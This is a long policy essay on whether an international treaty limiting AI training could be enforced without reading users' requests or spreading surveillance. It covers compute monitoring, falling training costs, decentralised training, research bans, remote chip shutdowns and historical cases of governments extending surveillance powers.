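Inference would then make up 32/38, or 84%, of the computing. The preamble to the EU's AI Act takes this problem into account by counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total.

A party cheating on the treaty could generate the attempts in a declared inference centre, copy out the best ones and adjust the weights at a hidden site that needs only 16% of the computing. Inspectors who ignored inference would miss most of the project's computing.

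Another difficulty is that the company has to keep readable records, because inspectors who hold only hashes of them may later ask for a sample. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which outlines such a scheme, acknowledges that these records contain customer data. Keeping them rules out zero data retention, but if a provider deletes everything, nobody can later check whether the work it reported as inference really was inference.

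This may be why Plan A's privacy caps are so low. If somebody secretly combined all 100,000 chips in the most private category, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The 100 million chips in the middle category could, in theory, do it in 42 minutes. Slow connections between the chips would make this far harder, but a large pool of unrecorded computing would still be a tempting place to hide a training run.

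### Telling them apart without reading anything

Electrical measurements are a promising alternative, since they contain no text. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports experiments on decoding, the stage of inference in which a model writes its answer token by token. The electrical signature of decoding stayed stable over five days of recording. The monitor raised a false alarm in 5 of 850 short periods, each at the very start of a run. On runs not used to set up the monitor, the false-alarm rate was 0.6%.

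The test was small, with less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day. All of it was decoding, whereas real services also have to process the user's request before they answer. The scores also overlapped slightly. Declared inference scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while ordinary training, non-AI work and hidden work alongside inference scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a score of 0.67 could come from declared inference or from any of the others.

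At a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 60 false alarms a day if the monitor took one reading a day from each chip. If inspectors responded to each alarm by examining users' requests, they would read a lot of conversations, even though the monitor itself doesn't collect any. A treaty could instead require inspectors to take more readings first, then have the company re-run a sample in a trusted cluster.

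Where inspectors put a network tap also affects how much they could learn about users. The tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's outside links would handle customers' requests. It would make it harder to get the results of secret training out, but wouldn't directly prevent the training. Taps on the connections between chips could provide further evidence of training. For some purposes, a meter that counts the traffic between chips without copying it might be enough.

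The same equipment can serve much broader purposes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, describes a design that could distinguish inference from training. The design could also check that a data centre runs only approved models, and only for uses that aren't on a blacklist. To check uses, software would have to examine what people asked the models to do. A treaty meant to cover only training would need to list the checks that the trusted cluster may run.

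Inspectors could catch some cheating from how many tokens each customer uses. Suppose a secret project wanted a trillion tokens of training data from somebody else's model. A person who uses 10,000 tokens a day uses 3.65 million a year, so the project would need as many tokens as 274,000 such people use in a year. Providers could report only customers who use more than 100 billion tokens a year, which would hardly ever include a private individual. A cheat could split its purchases among many accounts, as money launderers do with cash deposits, so providers would also need to look for accounts that seem to be controlled by the same customer.

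A developer's own reinforcement learning is easier to monitor, because the model practises on set tasks and no member of the public is involved. A treaty could require developers to keep separate chips for research and for customers. Inspectors could then examine the research chips closely but check only the power use and connections of the customer chips. Companies would dislike this, since they save money by moving chips between jobs as demand changes, but it would not reduce their users' privacy.

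With these arrangements, a treaty that limited only the size of training runs could probably be enforced without anyone reading what people ask AI. The evidence for this is still thin, especially for cases where an operator tries to deceive the monitors. A treaty that also restricted dangerous uses or AI research would be much harder to reconcile with private conversations. One reader of the July post suggested that software could flag hazardous requests, warn the user that the provider would keep them, and delete them if they turned out to be harmless. People would then know when the provider was keeping their requests, but the software would still have to scan every request. To enforce limits on AI research, an inspector would need to know what people had asked AI agents to do, because an agent's power use may look much the same whether it is designing a better algorithm or a spreadsheet.

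## Would monitoring have to spread as training gets cheaper?

Inspectors can confine themselves to large data centres only as long as training a dangerous model requires one. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, argued that this wouldn't last. He thought training would become so cheap that a lasting ban on advanced AI would plausibly require a "global police state".

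### Matthew Barnett's argument

He gets there in five steps:

1. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In image recognition, the amount had halved about every nine months.
2. Computing itself gets cheaper. Its price has halved every two to three years since 1945.
3. In time, people all over the world could therefore afford to train a dangerous model.
4. To keep a ban in force, governments would need very intrusive surveillance of those people. They would also have to stop researchers from sharing better algorithms, which is "ordinarily considered free speech".
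5. Every country would have to take part, because one that stayed out could become enormously rich. Governments haven't managed to get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward.

He used the human brain to show how far costs might fall. By one well-known estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds (about 32 years). If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a person, that much computation, which cost about $1 million in 2023, would be enough to train a human-level AI. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual started learning.

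Matthew Barnett was writing about indefinite bans, meaning restrictions that hold AI back for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a short pause would do more good than harm, and said he wasn't accusing its supporters of wanting a police state. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the evidence for a catastrophe was too weak.

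Scher and colleagues, who drafted the strictest treaty, accept much of this. They write that on present trends "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", but they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) adds that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. MIRI and its critic mostly agree about the trend, and MIRI's answer is to restrict the research behind it.

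### How fast the cost is falling

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

years = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln g

If the compute needed to train a given model halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, MIRI's general limit, would then need only 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's reporting begins, after about five years (ln 100 ÷ ln 2.5). If the compute needed fell threefold a year, it would take about four. Anyone could then train the model without telling the inspectorate, unless the inspectorate had lowered its thresholds by then.

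Several estimates put gains in algorithmic efficiency at close to threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives that figure from the falling price of using open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. For training, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

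Progress may be much faster for people who are only catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and estimates progress at 60-fold a year from a weighted average and 16-fold from the median. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also allows for tenfold or more a year, and counts better training data as well as better algorithms. Someone reproducing an old frontier model can use both, so the higher figures may be more relevant to a treaty.

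Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Astral Codex Ten's figure is similar, a 30% annual fall in price. If prices fall 30% a year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold, the cost of that capability falls each year by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3. At that rate, a $1.4 million training run would cost about $14,000 a little over three years later.

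A home computer would take somewhat longer to reach that point. A gaming PC with a fifth of an H100's computing power could do about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of non-stop running. The table shows how long it would take before a PC of the same price could train a given model in a year, if home hardware also improved by a factor of 1.43 annually.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | Model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
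|---|---|---|
| None (only hardware improves) | 17 years | 30 years |
| Twofold | 6 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | 4 years | 7 years |
| Sixfold | 3 years | 5 years |
| Sixteenfold | 2 years | 3 years |

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, but the uncertainty has a limited effect on this calculation. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that needs 100 times as much could be trained on a home computer only about four years later.

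Monitoring would have to spread sooner than the table suggests, because a treaty must also account for small clusters. To keep the same assurance as the compute needed for training falls to a third each year, MIRI would have to cut its limit for undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After four years the limit would be a fifth of an H100, which a single gaming PC would reach.

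Without a treaty, home computers wouldn't catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, far faster than home hardware improves. Home machines catch up in the table only because the target is fixed, as it would be under a treaty that froze AI at a set level.

### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

The shorter times in the table are probably underestimates for a single PC. Ordinary training methods need around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a graphics card with 32 gigabytes can train a model with up to about two billion weights. Frontier models have many times more. To train an equally capable model on one PC, the owner would have to use much slower methods, unless small models became as capable as today's large ones.

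Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements: the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵, so a hobbyist would benefit little from it.

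This finding also weakens the case for policing research. Matthew Barnett assumed that small experiments and freely shared ideas produce most algorithmic progress. If researchers instead need ever larger runs to make that progress, a cap on large runs would also slow the progress that could make the cap useless.

Peter Barnett points out, however, that an AI model capable of automating research could find better algorithms through inference alone, which MIRI's treaty would still allow. He also warns that small machines would matter immediately if someone trained a dangerous model and its weights leaked. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. Governments would then have to find small clusters that could run the model, even if training remained expensive.

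### Training over the internet

People can also train a model by combining many small machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two methods that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several of its data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Decentralised training has many independent contributors and no central coordinator, although no project has yet done without one entirely. Inspectors can still visit the large sites used for distributed training, but decentralised training could run on computers in people's homes.

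The main obstacle to training a model across home computers is the speed of their internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. In the simplest method, every machine exchanges a full set of updates after each training step. A typical home connection would need about eight days per exchange, and the run has about 235,000 steps, so it would take 5,000 years. Newer methods compress the updates and let each machine do up to 500 steps between exchanges. By a rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 participants using these methods would need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

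*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using computers that anyone could volunteer. The training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half of MIRI's general limit, and the model was broadly comparable to one Meta released in 2023. But each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have about 18 times the computing power of an H100, so a participant would already have been above MIRI's sixteen-chip limit.

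The other project did use home machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) split a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven parts, so that no participant's computer had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. The run used its hardware 63% as efficiently as a data centre run on H100s would have. It took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require a report under MIRI's draft. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken nearly 4,000 times as much computation.

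In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs were about a thousandth of frontier scale. They had been growing 20-fold a year, faster than frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts that this will happen before 2030, because organisers would struggle to attract enough machines. Its main comparison is Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network had enough raw speed to do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would have been a frontier run in the GPT-4 era.

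Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. This is reassuring for now because, as Alexander argues, not even the Chinese government could organise that in secret. But the share would shrink along with the compute needed. If that compute fell threefold a year, training the same model would take 0.02 to 0.04% of those devices after five years, which is still a few million if the world has eight billion of them. After ten years it would take about 7,000 to 14,000 devices, which a popular online project could recruit.

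Peter Barnett lists what governments could do if decentralised training became good enough to matter. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips allowed in each, have internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or ask intelligence agencies to find the participants. A limit on memory would require little monitoring if it applied only to what shops could sell. But checks by internet providers would examine the traffic of people whom nobody suspected of anything, much like the mass collection of phone records that European judges rejected. Barnett's list partly supports the prediction a critic of chip monitoring made in 2023, that the proposals would become more invasive if training over the internet succeeded.

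### MIRI's ban on research

MIRI's draft tries to prevent all this by stopping the research that makes training cheaper. Article VIII, published on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, restricts research into:

- methods that make frontier models more capable, or cheaper to develop or use;
- decentralised training, and training on consumer hardware;
- kinds of AI other than machine learning;
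- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

A division of the treaty's agency would sort this research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the agency review it. They would have to prevent "banned" research, and nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish it. The *Agora* project would fall under the article on two grounds, since its participants trained a model over the internet and largely on consumer hardware.

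Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about restricting research but see no alternative. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could make a treaty's thresholds obsolete with little warning. They also fear someone might find a completely different kind of AI that needs few chips.

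If the research ban worked, it would slow the spread of capability far more than any hardware measure. If algorithms stopped improving, it would take 17 years instead of four for a home computer to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

But the ban would extend monitoring to people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Monitoring these experts is surveillance in Lyon's narrow sense, and it would select people for their expertise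 rather than because of any evidence against them. It would still be far more limited than monitoring billions of home computers.

The rules on teaching and publishing would affect many more people. A lecturer might have to drop part of a course, and nobody could legally read a paper that its author couldn't publish. The agency could also change what the rules cover as conditions changed. The category that includes making frontier models cheaper to use is already so broad that it could cover an engineer who only wanted to reduce a chatbot's electricity bill.

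MIRI cites nuclear secrecy as a precedent in its notes to Article VIII. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. That weakens the precedent, and bomb design is also a much narrower subject than machine learning, which universities teach to huge numbers of students and which doctors and car makers use.

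Plan A, by contrast, requires companies to publish their methods. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might then publish an algorithm good enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to stricter rules if the political will existed, but he worried that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. MIRI's ban has the same drawback, because outsiders can't easily check a government's claims about a danger if the relevant research is secret.

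Enforcement might also get harder, because researchers could move to countries outside the treaty and AI agents could take over more of the research.

### Could a treaty avoid spreading?

The simplest way to keep monitoring from spreading is a time limit. Matthew Barnett's argument concerns bans that last for decades. A five-year treaty covering models that need 10²⁶ FLOP to train would end before a home computer could train one, unless progress were at the fast end of the estimates. Governments do sometimes lift such restrictions. Biologists who stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under safety rules.

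But temporary restrictions can become permanent. Germany shut down some of its nuclear plants for three months in 2011, and the pause turned into a complete phase-out. A pause on AI would be especially prone to this, because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe, and chips built during the pause could make progress sudden once it ended. MIRI wants its agreement to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. Plan A is meant to be finished by 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox, who published an interview with Kokotajlo, note that it lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers still can't make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A treaty that expired unless every party renewed it would address Matthew Barnett's objection better than a promise to end the treaty when AI is safe.

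Limits on chip production would slow the spread of cheap training less than their supporters might hope. Matthew Barnett calculated that if a ban raised the cost of making hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase. Even if home hardware stopped improving, algorithms that improved threefold a year would put a 10²⁴ FLOP model within reach of a gaming PC in five and a half years instead of four. Plan A's own cap is looser than current growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a cap that lets compute production grow fourfold a year, while the capacity of AI chips sold is now growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

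Peter Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing from the cloud. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but a small firm that wanted to keep its data on its own machines would lose that option.

Plan A's other idea is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train large models. According to Astral Codex Ten, this would happen only if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, which at current growth rates would be in the mid-2030s. Until the new chips were ready, governments might limit sales of the old kind through tradable permits, which would act like a tax. But hardware production is the wrong trigger, because algorithms that improved threefold a year would multiply what each device could do by 59,000 over ten years, which would matter far more than a doubling of hardware.

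Redesigning chips so that they can't be used for training would be much better for privacy than monitoring, because the chips wouldn't have to report on their owners, but it is less clear that it would work. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards designed to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and by 2022 miners had found a way around it on the others. Limits built into the hardware might last longer. A limit on memory would hinder training more than inference, because training needs many more bytes per weight. However, *Agora* shows that a group can divide a model among machines that are too small to hold it. Older computers without these limits would also remain in use for years.

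Finally, governments could leave the thresholds where they are and accept that the treaty will gradually stop working. It would delay the spread of a capability without preventing it, and no inspector would need to look at a home computer. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene in decentralised AI if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in time. For example, a model that finds security holes is less dangerous once better models have helped companies fix those holes.

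MIRI rejects this because some dangers may have no adequate defence. If anyone with a gaming PC could design a pandemic, governments' better AI would offer little protection. Whether monitoring would have to spread therefore depends partly on whether old frontier models are still dangerous after society has had several years to prepare. If they are, governments would face something close to Bostrom's case of the homemade nuclear bomb.

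One of Matthew Barnett's critics replied in 2023 that people and governments would almost certainly end a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Democracies probably would, if they faced the choice all at once. But the choice is more likely to come as a series of small changes, such as a limit of five chips instead of 16, then a register of graphics cards, then a duty on internet providers. A treaty could make those steps harder by fixing its lowest threshold in the text and requiring each country's legislature to approve any reduction.

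## Misuse of the monitoring system, compared with having no treaty

Even if monitoring never spread beyond large data centres, a government could misuse its powers over them. A ruler could use a list of every large AI site, and especially the ability to switch one off, to punish a critic or help a friend's company. But governments can also abuse AI without a treaty, so this risk has to be compared with the surveillance that would exist anyway.

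### The misuse argument

A critic who answered Mowshowitz's 2023 post put forward most of the argument, which has three steps:

1. Monitoring gives governments new means to see what computers are doing and to stop them.
2. Governments often extend such means beyond their original purpose.
3. As AI does more of the thinking that matters, access to it will become more important than access to almost any other resource.

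If all three are true, a treaty on training could give governments power over most of what people do. The critic feared that officials would decide which "machine minds" above a certain level of intelligence could exist, and forbid those they disliked.

The critic also doubted that governments would choose the privacy-preserving version of the technology. Even if Shavit's scheme worked, a government could prefer equipment that revealed more. The critic therefore wanted people to judge the proposal by the system their government would actually install. The critic accepted that the machinery might turn out to be necessary, but asked its supporters to be honest about the danger.

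An expert on AI workloads who has advised the US government on chip export controls thinks that whoever ran a strict system of chip control would have enough power to make authoritarian rule permanent, and that the result could plausibly be worse than human extinction. The expert also rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium, because the chips are a general-purpose technology. The expert spent months looking for a technical way to block only the most dangerous uses while leaving everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

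That conclusion is a stronger argument against rules on how people use AI than against a cap on training, which inspectors could partly enforce with power sensors and slow connections. The expert also supports some export controls and customer checks, so the expert and the treaty's supporters disagree partly about how strict the controls should be.

### How governments have extended their powers

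The second step has considerable historical support. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* gives the example of facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Police in Delhi acquired it in 2018 after a court case about missing children, and two years later they used it to identify people who had taken part in riots.

American phone records are a larger case. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. The National Security Agency used this power to collect phone records in bulk, arguing that all of them were relevant because some might prove useful later. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites the programme because it ran for years with a secret court's approval. The courts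 and Congress corrected the abuse only after Edward Snowden leaked evidence of it in 2013. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection a month later.

Foreign intelligence followed a similar course. Since 2008 a US law has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. This includes their messages with Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for a particular American's name or email address. It made up to 3.4 million such searches in 2021, more than half of them related to a single foreign hacking campaign. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and the number of searches fell to about 57,000 in 2023, though some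 of the drop came from a change in how it counted them. In 2024 Congress expanded the types of companies that must help with the collection, reportedly to include data centres.

The history of Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, shows how a system used to monitor transfers can also be used to block them. After September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding Swift's records in bulk to trace terrorists' money, and newspapers revealed the practice in 2006. A 2010 agreement between the United States and the European Union limited searches to terrorism and had Europol, the EU's police agency, check the American requests. In 2012, EU sanctions required Swift to disconnect Iranian banks, and in 2022 it disconnected several Russian ones. Many people approve of those sanctions, but banks had built the network only to send each other messages, not to enforce sanctions.

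Some monitoring systems do stay within their purpose. Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways since 2005, and roadside equipment photographs vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. The law forbids using the data for anything else, including criminal investigations. Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles on the motorways. Despite calls to change the law, the police couldn't use the toll data to find him, so they set up their own number-plate readers and used those to catch him.

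The wording of the law probably explains much of the difference. The word "relevant" allowed a secret reinterpretation, whereas the German law explicitly ruled out use under any other law. A treaty could copy the German wording. But the German police still photographed large numbers of innocent drivers with their own equipment, so a strict rule for one system doesn't prevent a government from building another.

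The risk of function creep also depends on the type of data. Investigators can use phone records or bank transfers in almost any kind of case, but a list of chip serial numbers would be little use to them outside a smuggling inquiry. A chip register would therefore carry a much lower risk than taps on inference.

### Stopping a chip without watching it

The critics' first step combines the power to observe computing with the power to stop it, but a treaty could include either one alone. For example, a sensor on a power cable can show that a chip is busy without being able to turn it off, and a remote shutdown mechanism doesn't have to reveal anything about the chip's work.

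In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes chips that need a regular code from the rival country. One way to build this would be for China to sign permits for American chips with a secret key, with each permit valid for perhaps a month. The chip would check the signature, run until the permit expired, and then stop unless a new one had arrived. Chinese chips would need American permits in the same way.

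Kokotajlo's other method needs no special chips. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the United States could do the same. Staff about to lose a site would presumably destroy its chips to keep the other side from getting them. He thinks seizing these sites would be less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres outside Washington. He suggests using both methods, in case one side hacks the permits.

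Plan A calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It is meant to deal with a danger that the plan itself creates, because countries would keep building data centres during a slowdown and could race much faster than before if the deal collapsed. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that are one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 with the chips they had added by then. Destroying all the chips built since the agreement would put both countries roughly back where they started.

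Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the danger added by a stockpile of chips depends on how dangerous the race would be without it. If the race were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10%, because a shortage of chips would keep progress fairly slow, a stockpile could make the race far more dangerous.

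The critic who objected to the AI Futures Project's network taps also worries that a country would trigger the destruction of both its own and its rival's AI chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain from doing so if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, and an unstable American president might do it for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might well disagree about whether a rival's AI project had become dangerous.

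The plan also has no formal procedure for settling disputes before anyone uses the weapon. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, shout and threaten until they agree. The critic asked whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

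A switch that only the rival country controls is less of a threat to ordinary citizens. The Chinese government couldn't use it against a Chinese company, because the United States would issue the permits. The danger would increase if a government could also stop chips at home, especially if it could choose which ones. Governments can already close a domestic data centre by cutting off the power or sending in the police, but they have to do so openly, and in a democracy the owner can go to court. If officials withheld a permit instead, they could blame a technical fault.

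In comments quoted on thezvi, Vitalik Buterin says Plan A's pause button would let any of two to five actors cause a "global compute winter", which would hurt everyone, including whoever caused it. He considers that a big improvement on a button that lets governments cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves. Engineers could build this difference into the permits. A single permit for all the chips in a country would only allow a shutdown of all of them at once. Separate permits for each chip would make it easier to punish one data centre that broke the rules, but also to shut down one newspaper's AI system.

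### China and the Nvidia H20

In the spring of 2025, American legislators proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

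Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer argued against adding them, because hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit any built-in way to disable a chip. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20. In August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. This made the Chinese suspicion easier to understand, though it didn't show that the chips themselves had a backdoor. By December, Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location.

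Vipra warned of this kind of distrust in an article about controls that the United States might impose on its own as a condition of export. Other countries couldn't verify that the United States hadn't also made unmonitored chips for itself, or added backdoors that only it knew about. A treaty could reduce this distrust by making the controls reciprocal and letting both sides inspect the designs. However, Vipra argues that countries need some trust before they can reach such an agreement, and that controls will encourage them to develop their own chips. The controls might then fail to achieve their purpose but still leave governments with more power to monitor companies and individuals.

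The H20 dispute somewhat supports that prediction. China reacted strongly to a remote shutdown switch that may never have existed, so it would be difficult to persuade it to accept a real one. Chinese leaders would presumably want the same power over American chips, and many Americans would object just as strongly. A treaty with monitoring but no remote shutdown would be easier to sign and would give governments less power to abuse. But if that treaty failed, governments would have no way to remotely shut down the chips already stockpiled.

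### What would happen without a treaty

Kokotajlo argues that a race would leave fewer checks on surveillance. In the 80,000 Hours interview he predicts that secret competition would end with only a few companies having large numbers of very capable AI systems. If the companies were all in one country, its government would have a strong reason to crush foreign competitors before they caught up. Outsiders wouldn't know what values the developers had trained into the systems. A president could secretly order companies to make their AI loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, and nobody could check whether he had.

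Kokotajlo said in an interview that Plan A's openness about training wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. Knowing that a government is abusing AI helps only if somebody has the power to stop it. Openness might accomplish little in China, where courts and newspapers can't easily challenge the leadership. It would help more in a country where voters or judges could act on what they learned.

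He also hopes that AI could replace some existing surveillance. A government would send an "auditing agent" to examine a person's data where it was stored, answer one question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete itself. Officials would learn the answer but never see the data. That would be better than a permanent government archive, but the agent would still search the data of people who weren't suspected of anything. A government could also change the question to ask who had attended a protest.

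Rival states would watch each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect rivals to sabotage it. To know when to act, a state would have to find out what was happening inside its rivals' data centres, and without inspectors it would have to rely on spying.

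### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic resisted a demand from its own government. It supplied AI to the US military but refused to let it use the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that officials threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions.

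Amodei argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for the whole population.

President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and the Pentagon went ahead with designating the company a supply-chain risk. That label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

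The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in a related case, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Anthropic's models unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing a restriction isn't the kind of risk the law covers. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

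The Pentagon also had a reasonable concern that a supplier could switch off technology the military depends on. Patel is very critical of the Pentagon's conduct, but says that in its position he might have refused the contract for that reason. He objects to the government trying to punish the company for refusing its terms.

Both sides of the treaty debate can use this case. The government needed neither a treaty nor a chip register to put pressure on an AI company, which supports Kokotajlo's view that having no treaty is dangerous too. But it did so with procurement powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, and it might repurpose powers over chips in the same way.

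### Patel's case against coordination

Patel thinks AI will favour mass surveillance whatever companies do, because it removes the need for people to watch the cameras and read the files. He estimates the cost of having AI look at one image every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. At 1,000 tokens an image and $0.10 per million tokens, the yearly figures are roughly:

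100 million cameras × 3.15 million images × 1,000 tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁷ tokens

3.2 × 10¹⁷ tokens × $0.10 per million ≈ $32 billion

He rounds this to $30 billion and expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year. If he is right, the cost would be about $3 million after four years. His estimate leaves out the cost of connecting the cameras, many of which are private, and of acting on what the software detects. He also says that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with companies, overlooking the *Carpenter* ruling.

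A treaty on training would do little to stop the government from using AI for surveillance. A model with 10 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model, could do this on about half a million H100s. Inspectors would see a very large number of chips running inference, which the treaty would allow. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough for this by 2028 at the latest, so the government wouldn't need the cooperation of any leading company. This weakens the hope that more AI companies in more countries would protect people from surveillance, since the government needs only one suitable model.

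He also fears that governments would no longer be restrained by the reluctance of the people who carry out their orders. East German border guards didn't fire on the crowds at the Berlin Wall in 1989, but an AI system that always obeyed its owner would have.

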